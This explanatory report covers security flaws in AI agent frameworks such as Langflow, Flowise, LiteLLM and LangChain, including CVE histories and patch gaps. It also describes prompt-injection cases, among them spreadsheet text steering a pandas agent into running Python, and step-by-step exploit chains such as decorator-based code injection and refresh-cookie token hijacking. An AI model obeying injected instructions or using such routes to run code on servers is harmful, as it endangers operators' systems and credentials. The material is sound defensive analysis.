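# Security vulnerabilities in frameworks for building AI applications and agents

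## What these frameworks do and how an attacker reaches them

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, query a database or send an email on its own, so developers build applications around it to do these things. Many start from a framework, which is ready-made software for building LLM applications and agents. An agent is an application in which the model chooses what to do next to finish a task. It acts through tools, which are ordinary program functions, such as a database search, that the developer makes available to the model. The framework assembles the text the model reads (the prompt), sends it to the model, interprets the reply and runs any tool the reply specifies.

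Researchers have reported serious security flaws in these frameworks since at least 2023. The worst allow remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. One flaw can affect many applications because they are built on the same few frameworks. Microsoft, whose security researchers look for such flaws in its own framework and others, describes the risk as systemic.

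### Libraries, visual builders and gateways

LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are code libraries. A developer installs one and calls its functions from their own program. The library has no web address or user accounts. It runs inside the developer's program and can access whatever that program can, including files, database connections and the secret keys for a model provider.

Visual builders, such as Langflow and Flowise, are frameworks that run as web servers. Users build an application in the browser by connecting components such as a chat box, a model and a document store. The server saves the application as data, called a flow, and turns that data into running code when someone uses it. The server provides endpoints for these tasks, which are web addresses that each accept one kind of request, such as saving a flow or uploading a file.

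Some visual builders also let users write their own code. Langflow's documentation page *Security* describes Langflow as a development environment and "code execution platform". Users can write Python in the browser, and the server runs it with full access to the server's process, files and network. Langflow does not isolate users of the same server process from each other. It offers a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code from affecting the rest of the machine, but only for certain components. According to Langflow's *Block custom components*, the code of a user-written component runs in the server process itself when the server builds the flow. From version 1.13.2, only administrators may write such components unless the server's operator chooses otherwise.

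An LLM gateway is a slightly different thing. It builds no applications, but stands between them and the models. LiteLLM is a gateway that an organisation runs on its own server, where it offers one endpoint in front of more than 100 model providers. An application sends its request to the gateway, which forwards it to the right provider and passes back the response. Staff and applications each get a "virtual key" with its own budget and list of permitted models, so the real provider keys can stay on the gateway. That makes the gateway a store of credentials. Control Plane, a hosting company, lists what a LiteLLM server needs: the provider keys, a key that encrypts the provider keys in the database, and a master key that opens the administration pages and creates virtual keys. (LiteLLM also exists as a Python library, meant for developers who have a single application and no need of virtual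 keys or spending controls.)

Both gateways and frameworks can connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools. The settings for these connections can themselves be insecure. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that scans agent software for weaknesses, including MCP settings that give a tool access to too much of the disk, connect to unverified third-party servers or contain secret keys.

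### One request, step by step

LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration* includes a record of a small agent answering questions about a spreadsheet of Titanic passengers. One harmless request goes as follows.

1. The program loads the spreadsheet from a web address.
2. The user asks how many people have more than three siblings.
3. The framework builds a prompt out of its standing instructions, a description of the one available tool (a Python interpreter), the user's question and the first few rows of the table.
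4. The model replies with a tool call: it names the interpreter and supplies one line of Python that picks out the matching rows and counts them.
5. The framework hands that line to the interpreter, which runs it and returns the number 30.
6. The framework adds the number to the conversation and calls the model again. The model now writes a sentence with the answer, and since it asks for no further tool, the process stops.

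LangChain no longer maintains the package that contains this agent, but its current agents run the same loop. In *create_agent*, the framework sends the list of messages to the model, runs any tools the model calls, and adds their results to the list. It repeats these steps until the model replies without a tool call.

Another question in the same record shows how much freedom the loop gives the model. The user asked for the square root of the average age, and the model's code failed because the interpreter had not loaded Python's math library. The framework returned the error message to the model, which wrote a line that loaded the library, tried again and succeeded. No developer had written that step. A model following an attacker's instructions has the same freedom.

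There are several places in this trace where data from outside can turn into something more powerful.

The user's question, the rows of the table and the results of earlier tool calls all enter the model's input as text alongside the developer's instructions, and a model cannot reliably tell which text it should obey. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker need not be the person asking the question. LangChain's *create_pandas_dataframe_agent* includes the table's first five rows in the prompt by default, so a sentence in a cell near the top of a spreadsheet reaches the model even if the user never looks at it.

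The model wrote the line of Python in the trace, and everything in the prompt influenced it. The interpreter that runs the line is what security researchers call a sink, an operation that is dangerous when an attacker controls its input. Other sinks start programs, write files or send queries to a database. The model's output may get very little checking before it reaches a sink. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* examined the source code of an earlier version of this agent and found that its cleaning step removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python". LangChain now makes developers switch on code execution explicitly, through a setting with "dangerous" in its name, and tells them not to use the agent with untrusted input.

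Outside data can also become a file path or a network request. In the trace, the developer fixed the location of the spreadsheet. If a stranger could choose it, they could name another file on the server, or a web address to which the server would then send a request. That address might belong to an internal machine that the stranger cannot reach directly. The model can also supply the path. Microsoft found that one version of Semantic Kernel had accidentally exposed a file-download tool to the model, and the model's output determined where on the host machine the file was saved. Microsoft advises treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

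### Two routes of attack

An attacker can directly target the web interface of a visual builder or gateway, because these servers answer requests from the network. The attacker sends a request that the server handles wrongly, perhaps by running code from it or by failing to ask for a login. No model needs to act. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks in September on a Langflow flaw that lets people run Python on the server without logging in. Two months later, Langflow fixed two more critical flaws that attackers could use without an account, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

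Some access without a login is deliberate. Langflow users can share a flow by link, and anyone with the link can run it without an account, as if they were its owner. By default, Langflow runs the server's own copy of each component for these visitors instead of the code stored in the flow, and it rejects any component it does not recognise. An operator can turn this protection off.

The other route is through the model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, the model produces a tool call that suits the attacker, and the framework executes it. Microsoft's researchers tried this on a hotel-search agent they had built with Semantic Kernel, and a single prompt started a program on the machine hosting the agent. This route is less certain than the direct one because the model may not act on the text. But the attacker may never have to contact the server if a legitimate user can be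 relied on to give the agent a document containing the text. This route also applies to code libraries, which have no endpoints of their own to attack.

Langflow has had flaws of both sorts. Its CSV Agent component puts LangChain's spreadsheet agent into a flow, where a user types a question in one chat box and the answer appears in another. LangChain leaves code execution off until a developer enables it, but Langflow's component had it permanently on. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026), this let an attacker use prompt injection to run Python and operating-system commands on the server. Version 1.8.0 fixed the flaw.

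*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between these routes to define two kinds of vulnerability. An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only through something a model generates or decides. The model may write a harmful piece of code or database query, it may choose a tool or fill in the tool's parameters, or a later part of the program may display or interpret its output unsafely. An ecosystem vulnerability is an ordinary software flaw in an LLM-related product, which an attacker can exploit without any model acting. The paper's examples include a LiteLLM flaw that let a request parameter control where the server sent its own network requests, and a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious model file run code as the library loaded it, without the model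 generating any output.

The easiest way to tell an ecosystem vulnerability from an LLM-in-the-loop one is to check whether the attack would still work without the model. If it would, the flaw is an ecosystem vulnerability. The entry point can be misleading. A prompt injection typed into a public chat page comes through the web interface, but the flaw is still an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if the damage depends on the model's reply. Most recorded flaws in LLM-related software are ecosystem vulnerabilities.

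### How defenders identify and rank flaws

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-27966 for the flaw in Langflow's CSV Agent. Most CVEs have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a score of 9.0 or above is critical.

OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the CSV Agent flaw a score of 9.8. The score reflects an attack that works over the network, is not complicated, and needs neither a login nor any action by a legitimate user. It is the same for a company whose public chatbot uses the CSV Agent and for a student who has Langflow on a laptop and has never opened that component. It also does not account for which keys the server holds or whether anyone has attacked it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD)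 states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The NVD's own scores cover only the innate features of a flaw, not the circumstances of any particular organisation, and where a vendor publishes no details, the NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10. Since April 2026, its parent agency, NIST (2026), has not routinely added a score when the body that submitted the CVE has already given one.

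To find out whether attackers have used a flaw, defenders consult the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to SecurityWeek, CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the real world, and there is a clear remedy. The catalogue contains only a small fraction of all CVEs. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, whereas NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited it, because attacks can go unnoticed.

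US government practice has moved away from the severity score. In June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritise patches by four factors: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. According to FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. The CSV Agent flaw shows how this kind of assessment differs from a severity score. On 26 February CISA judged that an attacker could automate the exploit and gain total control, but that only a proof of concept existed (reproduced in GCVE, 2026).

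### Why attackers want these servers

An attacker who finds a flaw in an ordinary web application usually has to work out how to use it to run code. A visual builder such as Langflow runs code for its users as a normal feature, so an attacker may only need to reach that feature without permission.

The server is also valuable to attackers because of the data and credentials it can access. A flow that answers questions from a company's documents needs access to those documents and a key for a model provider, which charges for use. Langflow's installation notes list entering such keys among a new user's first steps. Attackers have used compromised framework servers to reach the accounts and networks connected to them.

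Langflow and LiteLLM's gateway are easy to set up. Nader's *Introducing Custom Components* (2023) presented Langflow as a free tool for quick prototyping and experimentation, and Langflow still starts with one command. LiteLLM's gateway has a one-line installer. Many operators no doubt set up their servers with care, but Langflow leaves it to the operator to isolate the server from other systems and to separate users who should not see each other's data. That work takes much longer than installation, and someone trying out an idea has little reason to do it before the idea has proved useful.

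## Server endpoints that run submitted code

Every component in Langflow, such as a chat box or a document store, is a piece of Python code that defines its inputs, its outputs and what it does with them. The server uses this code when a user adds the component to a flow. Users can edit the code or write their own components. A saved flow contains the code of its components as well as the connections between them.

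The server checks this code for mistakes while a user is editing a component. When someone uses the flow, the server builds each component by executing the code that defines it.

Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, called this "remote code execution as a feature". Sunkavally, who works for the security company Horizon3, thought four Langflow CVEs from 2024 looked questionable because they seemed to require that the attacker already had an account or that the operator had turned logins off. In either case, the attacker could run code on the server anyway. Horizon3 therefore looked for code execution that did not need a login.

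### The endpoint that checks code

Langflow's endpoint for checking a component's code did not require a login, and it executed parts of the code to check them. Horizon3 found this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, within minutes of opening Langflow's source code.

The endpoint did not run everything it received. It handled a submission in four steps.

1. It parsed the text, breaking it into statements without running them.
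2. It picked out the function definitions and the imports, which are statements that load other Python files (modules).
3. It checked each import by loading the module.
4. It checked each function definition by executing it.

The last step, executing the function definition, is less safe than it looks. It creates the function and gives it a name so that other code can use it later, but it does not run the instructions inside the function. According to Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291*, Langflow's code was written on the assumption that this step is harmless.

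But Python runs some parts of a definition immediately, including default values and decorators. A default value is used when the caller doesn't supply an argument. In `def stamp(letter, date=today())`, Python calls `today()` when it reads the definition, even if nobody ever uses `stamp`. A decorator is a line above the definition that changes how the function behaves, for instance by restricting a web page to logged-in users. Python evaluates the decorator to finish the definition. Both places accept any expression, including one that starts a program on the server. Horizon3 used a decorator, and another researcher soon published an exploit that used a default value.

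An attacker could also see a command's output by putting it in an error message, which the server sent back when the submitted code failed. Horizon3 showed that this could reveal the username and password of Langflow's superuser, the account with the most privileges.

Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the missing authentication by putting the endpoint behind a login, but it did not fix the code injection, so any logged-in user could still run code through the endpoint. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) includes both classifications of the flaw. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE, filed it under missing authentication, and NIST filed it under code injection.

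Months later, in July 2025, researchers at Trend reported another flaw in the same endpoint through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes such findings to vendors. They found that the endpoint ran text sent to it as Python, without requiring a login, and as root, the account with full control of the operating system. The programme asked Langflow for a status update in September and for a fix in October, then published the flaw in January 2026 without a fix. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-0768), lists no affected versions and gives no remedy except restricting access to Langflow.

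The advisory also doesn't explain how an attacker gets past the login that Langflow added in 1.3.0. One likely way is automatic login, which was on by default at the time and gave any visitor a superuser's session. The security company Resecurity describes a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-0770, in the same endpoint. In versions up to 1.7.3, default values and decorators still ran during the check, as they had in 2025.

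### The endpoint for public flows

The endpoint for public flows, which users share by link, does not require a login. A visitor to a public chatbot sends a question and the flow's identifier. The server should then load the saved flow, build its components and pass the question to them.

According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), the request also had an optional field that could hold an entire flow. If the caller filled it in, the server built the caller's flow and ignored the saved one. This flaw is CVE-2026-33017, and an attack on it goes like this:

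1. The attacker sends the identifier of a public flow, together with a flow of their own that has Python code in one of its components.
2. The server looks up the identifier, confirms that the flow is public and finds its owner.
3. The server starts building the attacker's flow as if the owner had asked for it.
4. To build the component, the server takes out its code and executes the definitions in it. The attacker's code runs at this point, before the flow itself has started.

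Unlike the code-checking endpoint, this one also executed assignments, which store a value under a name, so an attacker did not need the trick with decorators or default values. The person who reported the flaw tested it on Langflow 1.7.3, and the attack worked in all six runs.

The attack requires a public flow because the server won't start building in the second step without the identifier of one. The identifiers are long, so an attacker would normally take one from a shared link, which is not hard to find when a company has put a demo or a chatbot online. Any public flow will work, since the server never uses its contents. Where automatic login was on, an attacker could create a public flow first.

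The advisory recommended fixing this by removing the optional field, so that the server would always load a public flow from its own database. Langflow could not require a login instead, because that would have shut out the visitors the endpoint was for. Sources differ on which release first contained the fix. OSV lists 1.8.1 as the last vulnerable version and GitLab links to release 1.8.2, but Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)* tells users to install 1.9.0 or later.

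Version 1.9.0 may not have fully fixed the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes a flaw in the same endpoint that let visitors supply Python as a component's code until version 1.9.2. Its description is so similar to the earlier entry's that the two may partly cover the same flaw.

By July 2026, Langflow had a function meant to stop visitors to public flows from running components that execute code. It relied on a list of forbidden components, and IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-13448 to gaps in that list. (IBM has owned Langflow since buying its parent company, DataStax, in early 2025.) The list omitted several agents that run code, including the CSV Agent, which had already had a critical flaw of its own that year.

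A list like this fails whenever developers add a component that runs code and forget to put it on the list. By default, Langflow rejects components it does not recognise, but this would not have blocked the CSV Agent because it is one of Langflow's own components.

### Endpoints for other agents and applications

Langflow can also publish a flow as an agent that other agents call over the network, which IBM calls agent-to-agent (A2A) access. This gave outsiders another path to the same code, and Langflow's developers had not applied the guard there. IBM's August 2026 bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities*, describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-19286, which IBM scored 9.8. A caller without an account could run Python on the server if the operator had turned on A2A access and published an agent flow that required no authentication.

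IBM disclosed another critical flaw, CVE-2026-110186, in October. Langflow can offer its flows as tools to other applications through MCP, and an application begins by requesting a list of the available tools, a step called enumeration. The Hacker News quotes IBM's description of the flaw as "unauthenticated remote code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". The request should only return information, and IBM has not explained how it leads to running code.

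*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) suggests how the attack works. The attacker first obtains a superuser's session through automatic login, using another flaw from the same bulletin. The attacker then lists Langflow's MCP tools, finds the ones that create and run flows, and uses them to build a flow with malicious Python in a component. If Trent is right, listing the tools only helps the attacker find them, and the code runs through Langflow's normal process for building components. This fits how Langflow works, but IBM has not confirmed it.

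A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, provides some evidence for the early part of this account. It connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the tools, but it does not run code on the server. The module was tested with automatic login turned on. IBM's bulletin does not make clear whether turning that setting off protects a server, so operators cannot count on it as a substitute for upgrading. Versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 came out on the same day, but only 1.13.0 has the fix.

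### Running code by writing a file

CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in Langflow's file-upload endpoint, let callers write files outside the upload directory but did not execute anything directly. Tenable, the security company that reported the flaw, found that Langflow used the caller's filename without removing two-dot sequences. In a file path, two dots mean "the directory above this one", so a caller could choose a name that placed the file anywhere the server's process was allowed to write. The Stack reported that version 1.9.0 contains the fix.

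An attacker who can place files freely can usually get one of them to run, because computers run many files automatically. Operating systems run certain scripts on a schedule or whenever the machine restarts. Python searches a known set of directories for modules and executes a module's code when a program first imports it. If the attacker puts a file in one of those directories under a name that the server will import, the server runs it.

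While working on CVE-2025-3248, Horizon3 considered making the code-checking endpoint run a malicious module already on the server's disk. The endpoint loaded any module named in a submission, but Horizon3 found no way to put a malicious one there, so it used decorators instead. CVE-2026-5027 gives an attacker a way to write such a module to the disk.

The first attackers VulnCheck saw exploiting CVE-2026-5027, a file-writing flaw, on its honeypots (decoy servers) wrote only what appeared to be test files. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026), a later intruder used the flaw to install remote-control software and a program that collects credentials.

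### Settings treated as code

Flowise had a flaw that was just as serious and easier to avoid. Its CustomMCP component connects a flow to an MCP server using settings that the user types in. These settings should be in JSON, a text format that holds only data. According to Flowise's advisory for CVE-2025-59528, the server converted the text by passing it to a JavaScript function that compiles and runs its input as a program. Code typed into the settings therefore ran with the full privileges of the server's process, so it could read files and start other programs. The flaw affected version 3.0.5, and Flowise fixed it in 3.0.6.

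The flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10, which implies that an attacker needs no account. According to Flowise's advisory, however, the attacker needs an API token, which programs use to identify themselves to the server. The danger to a server therefore depends partly on who can get a token.

Langflow has to run its users' code somewhere to support custom components. Flowise did not need to run code to read a connection's settings, because an ordinary JSON parser turns the text into data without executing it. One patch could therefore remove the cause of the Flowise vulnerability completely.

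Langflow's August bulletin includes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-19295, in how it handled the field that records what type of value an input accepts, such as text or a number. Langflow passed this field to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, which evaluated it as Python. A logged-in user could run operating-system commands by putting code in the field. This worked even if the operator had forbidden custom components, because the attacker did not have to change any field that Langflow treated as code.

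### Whether the patches removed the cause

The Langflow flaws that could give outsiders control of a server affected the following versions.

| Flaw | Way in | Affected versions | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checking | Before 1.3.0 | 1.3.0 | Sunkavally |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Code checking | Not stated | None when published | Zero Day Initiative |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public flows | Up to 1.8.1 | 1.8.2 or 1.9.0 (sources differ) | OSV, Qualys |
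| CVE-2026-5027 | File upload | Before 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 | The Stack |
| CVE-2026-48519 | Public flows | Before 1.9.2 | 1.9.2 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-13448 | Public flows | 1.0.0 to 1.10.1 | 1.10.2 | IBM |
| CVE-2026-19286 | Agent-to-agent access | 1.0.0 to 1.11.1 | 1.11.2 | IBM |
| CVE-2026-110186 | MCP tool listing | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 | The Hacker News |

Apart from the file-upload flaw, these vulnerabilities have much the same cause. The server executes text from a caller as Python inside its own process. Langflow's developers mostly responded by blocking the specific route an attack used. They added a login to the code-checking endpoint in 2025, but the public-flow endpoint remained open to a similar attack for another year.

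Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from January, was a public warning about the function that evaluates a custom component's code. OSV's trace of CVE-2026-33017, published in March, runs through the same function. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a missing login on an MCP endpoint as "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation".

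Not every later CVE should be counted as a failed patch. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw in Langflow's code-checking endpoint, with a score of 9.9. Up to version 1.10.0, the endpoint ran any logged-in user's code without a sandbox. By Sunkavally's 2025 reasoning, this was hardly a vulnerability, since every user could run code by design. Sunkavally could not see why Langflow distinguished superusers from regular users.

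Operators can now forbid custom components, and those who do expect that their users can't run Python. A way around that restriction is therefore a flaw, even if using it requires an account. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* covers several such bypasses. Some of the rise in reported flaws during 2026 probably comes from this stricter standard for what counts as a flaw.

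Some of the newer defences also go beyond fixing a single endpoint. The guard for public flows protects several endpoints, and version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default, which removes an easy first step for attackers. But the guard works only where developers remember to call it, as the agent-to-agent flaw showed. A check inside the function that executes the code would cover every endpoint that uses it, including any added later.

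Inspecting the code before it runs has not been reliable either. Langflow has an assistant that writes components for users, and it scans them for dangerous operations. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reported weaknesses in the scanning, and the October bulletin described another flaw that let a user with few privileges get the assistant to produce code that runs operating-system commands. Python offers so many ways to express the same operation that a scanner is likely to miss some.

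Langflow still runs user-written components in the server's own process, with access to the server's files and keys, so the cause shared by most of these flaws remains. Changing this would require removing custom components or moving them into a separate process with very limited access. Until then, installing the latest version closes the known ways in, but a new endpoint that passes a caller's text to the same code could open another.

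## Missing logins and hijacked browser sessions

In March 2025, Langflow's developers required a login for the code-checking endpoint. This did little to keep attackers out of servers with default settings, because Langflow logged in every visitor automatically. Attackers have also found a way to take over the session of someone who logged in properly. In both cases the attacker gets a real user's permissions, which in Langflow normally include running Python on the server.

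### Automatic login

Langflow did not originally require users to sign in. According to its 2024 documentation, an automatic login setting preserved this behaviour from versions before 0.5 and was on by default. Anyone who opened the visual editor became the superuser and shared one workspace with everybody else.

After login, Langflow recognises a user by a token, a string of characters that the browser sends with later requests in place of a password. With automatic login on, an endpoint issued the superuser's token to the visual editor, and to anyone else who could reach the server, without asking for a password. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on this behaviour (CVE-2026-9103) states that the token was valid for 365 days.

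The endpoint also undermined a protection that Langflow added later. An older version of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains that programs could send requests to the server without any credentials before version 1.5. From version 1.6, they needed an API key by default, but the visual editor still signed everyone in. A program without a key could therefore request the superuser's token, and Obsidian Security found that the code-checking endpoint accepted either a key or a token.

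CVE-2026-9198 combines this behaviour with CVE-2026-8481, the flaw that let any logged-in user run code through the code-checking endpoint. The attacker requests a superuser token, then sends it to the endpoint along with Python code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) states that the attack worked on default installations of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and recommends version 1.10.1.

The severity scores are a poor guide to how the two parts of the attack work together. IBM gave the combined attack 9.8, but Intruder lists a score of 9.9 for CVE-2026-8481, even though an attacker needs an account to use it. CVE-2026-8481 scores higher because its rating is based on the assumption that damage can spread beyond Langflow. An operator who trusted every user might reasonably have ignored CVE-2026-8481 without realising that automatic login made everyone on the network a user.

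IBM published the combined flaw on 2 July 2026. Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) reports that a public demonstration of the attack appeared the same month and that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 4 August. Neither IBM nor CISA named an attacker or described the attacks.

IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-8057 describes a similar attack, in which an attacker used a freely issued superuser token on the endpoint for creating custom components. The attack took two requests, and IBM attributed it partly to "insecure defaults". The developers responded by checking components against a list of known code and by letting only administrators create new ones, though the second measure would do little on a server that makes every visitor an administrator.

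### Fixes that left a way in

Turning off automatic login did not always secure a Langflow server. Horizon3's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* reports that in version 1.10.1 and earlier, Langflow created a superuser account with a fixed, publicly known username and password when automatic login was on. Langflow was supposed to remove this account when the operator turned the setting off. However, it kept the account if it had a record of a login to it, and automatic login created such a record during normal use. An operator who used the server before turning automatic login off could therefore leave the superuser account active with its publicly known password.

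IBM published CVE-2026-13446, which appears to be the same flaw, and fixed it in version 1.10.2. Langflow no longer starts with the old default password when login is required.

IBM disclosed another authentication flaw, CVE-2026-93680, on 28 October. It let attackers without an account bypass security restrictions. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) notes that the flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that IBM offered no workaround.

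IBM did not explain how the bypass works, but the Metasploit module for it uses Langflow's MCP endpoint, which has a history of missing logins. Langflow's documentation for version 1.5 stated that its MCP endpoints "never require authentication", even though most other endpoints did. In August 2026, IBM reported that Langflow could treat anonymous MCP callers as the superuser if its MCP Composer feature was on. The function meant to decide which authentication settings required an API key left out the default setting.

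According to The Hacker News, IBM described one of the four flaws in the October bulletin as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". IBM did not say which one. CVE-2026-93680 is the most likely candidate, since it concerns authentication and the Metasploit test had automatic login enabled. The module's author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's. As of CISA's 30 October update, the flaw was not in the KEV catalogue.

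Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixed the bypass and turned automatic login off by default. The release notes list the new default as a breaking change, meaning it can stop existing installations from working as before. A new user must now choose a superuser password before the server will start.

Upgrading does not necessarily secure an old server. The current version of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* warns that automatic login stays on if the operator's settings file enables it. Turning it off doesn't cancel tokens or API keys that Langflow has already issued, so an attacker who collected a 365-day token before the upgrade might still be able to use it.

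### How browsers keep websites apart

Someone who always logs in with a strong password can still lose control of their session because of how browsers handle requests that a page from one website sends to another.

Most websites use cookies to remember who has logged in. A cookie is a small piece of data that a server gives to a browser, and the browser automatically sends it back with later requests to that server. If a user visits a hostile page while logged in to their bank, a script on the page could send a request to the bank. If the browser attached the bank's cookie, the request would look as if it came from the customer. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

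Browsers normally prevent a script from reading a response from another origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port at the start of a web address. For example, a script on another site may be able to send a request to a bank, but it cannot read the account balance in the reply.

Some applications need an exception to this rule, for instance because their visual editor and server have different addresses. The server can make one through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), by listing the origins whose scripts may read its responses and specifying whether they may also read responses to requests that carry cookies.

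A cookie's SameSite setting controls when the browser sends it with requests from other websites. With "Lax", the browser sends the cookie when the user follows a link to the site, but not when a script on another website makes a request in the background. With "None", the browser can send it in both cases.

### How a hostile page took over Langflow

Langflow's CORS settings allowed scripts on any website to read its responses, including responses to requests sent with cookies. Obsidian Security's researchers initially thought this was harmless because most endpoints required an access token in a part of the request that browsers don't fill in automatically, and the cookie containing that token had its SameSite attribute set to Lax.

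Langflow also stored a refresh token in a second cookie. When the access token expired, the browser could exchange the refresh token for a new access token without another login. The refresh token lasted up to a week. Its cookie was set to SameSite=None, and the endpoint that exchanged the token made no other check on who sent the request. These weaknesses allowed the attack known as CVE-2025-34291.

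1. A user who is logged in to Langflow opens the attacker's page in the same browser.
2. A script on the page sends a request to Langflow's refresh endpoint, and the browser attaches the refresh cookie.
3. Langflow accepts the cookie and returns a new access token and a new refresh token.
4. The CORS settings let the script read the response, so the attacker now has both tokens.
5. The script sends Python code to the code-checking endpoint with the access token, and the server runs it.

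The user does not have to click anything on the page. In Obsidian's demonstration, the attack took a few seconds and displayed secrets from the server on the attacker's page. The researchers ran Langflow over HTTPS because browsers do not send this cookie over unencrypted connections. VulnCheck's *Langflow <= 1.6.9 CORS Misconfiguration to Token Hijack & RCE* gives the flaw a score of 9.4.

A stricter setting for either the cookie or CORS would have stopped the attack, because the refresh endpoint needed the cookie to issue tokens and the script needed the CORS exception to read them. Obsidian hoped that a planned sandbox for the code-checking endpoint would remove the remaining risk of code execution. That seems optimistic, because an attacker with a hijacked account could still have run code by writing a custom component.

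### Why a private network does not stop it

A company may run Langflow on an internal network that accepts no connections from the internet, but its employees' browsers can reach both the server and public websites. When an employee visits a hostile page, the page's script sends malicious requests from the employee's computer, inside the network, so a firewall that blocks outside connections does not stop them. The script can then send whatever it reads back to the attacker.

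The attacker needs to know the server's address so the script can send requests to it. On Obsidian's demonstration page, the tester typed in the address. A real attacker would have to find or guess the name of an internal server, so the attack is harder to carry out against random visitors than against a company the attacker has studied.

Automatic login makes a similar attack possible without a refresh cookie. In its bulletin on CVE-2026-9103, IBM warned that the permissive CORS settings could let any website steal a superuser token. The site would only need to request one. The attack could also affect someone who runs Langflow on a laptop and has never logged in. The address would be easy to guess because Langflow has a default local address.

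### A slow fix

Obsidian reported CVE-2025-34291 on 29 July 2025. The developers changed the visual editor the same day, but this had no effect because only the server could change the settings of this cookie. Version 1.6.0, released in September, let operators restrict which websites could read Langflow's responses but left the default unchanged. When Obsidian published its research on 5 December, the attack still worked on the latest version, 1.6.9.

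Obsidian suspected that the developers were worried about breaking installations where the visual editor and the server have separate addresses. These installations can need both a CORS exception and a cookie that works across websites. Obsidian suggested sending the refresh token in a request header instead of a cookie. The browser would then never attach the token automatically, so a hostile page could not use it.

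NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* lists Langflow versions up to 1.6.9 as vulnerable. Adlam's *Langflow CVE-2025-34291* reports that CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 21 May 2026. The Iranian hacking group MuddyWater has reportedly exploited the flaw.

Langflow's refresh cookie is now set to Lax by default, which blocks the second step of the attack from an unrelated website. The developers had also planned that version 1.7 would stop accepting requests with cookies from every origin by default, but the current documentation still lists accepting them as the default, with a warning that this can be a security risk. The documentation also includes an instruction to set the refresh cookie to None if the visual editor and server are on different websites. If the documentation is accurate, an operator who follows that instruction and leaves the CORS settings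 alone will recreate the combination that Obsidian exploited.

### The dispute over defaults

The Hacker News pointed out that Langflow 1.12.8 had automatic login on by default. According to the feature's description in the source code, it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

There are reasonable arguments for this choice. Many people first run Langflow on their own computer, where they are the only user and a password seems unnecessary. Changing the default could also lock existing users out. When version 1.5 introduced authentication for API requests, the developers initially left it off so that upgrading wouldn't change existing behaviour. Langflow's documentation also told operators to turn automatic login off and not to expose the server directly to the internet. On this view, operators who ignore those instructions are responsible for the result.

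But operators tend to leave settings unchanged, particularly when the software already works. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned in August that attackers were reportedly exploiting CVE-2026-9198, a flaw that affects default installations. Some operators had evidently left automatic login on where attackers could reach Langflow, though the alert does not give the number of operators.

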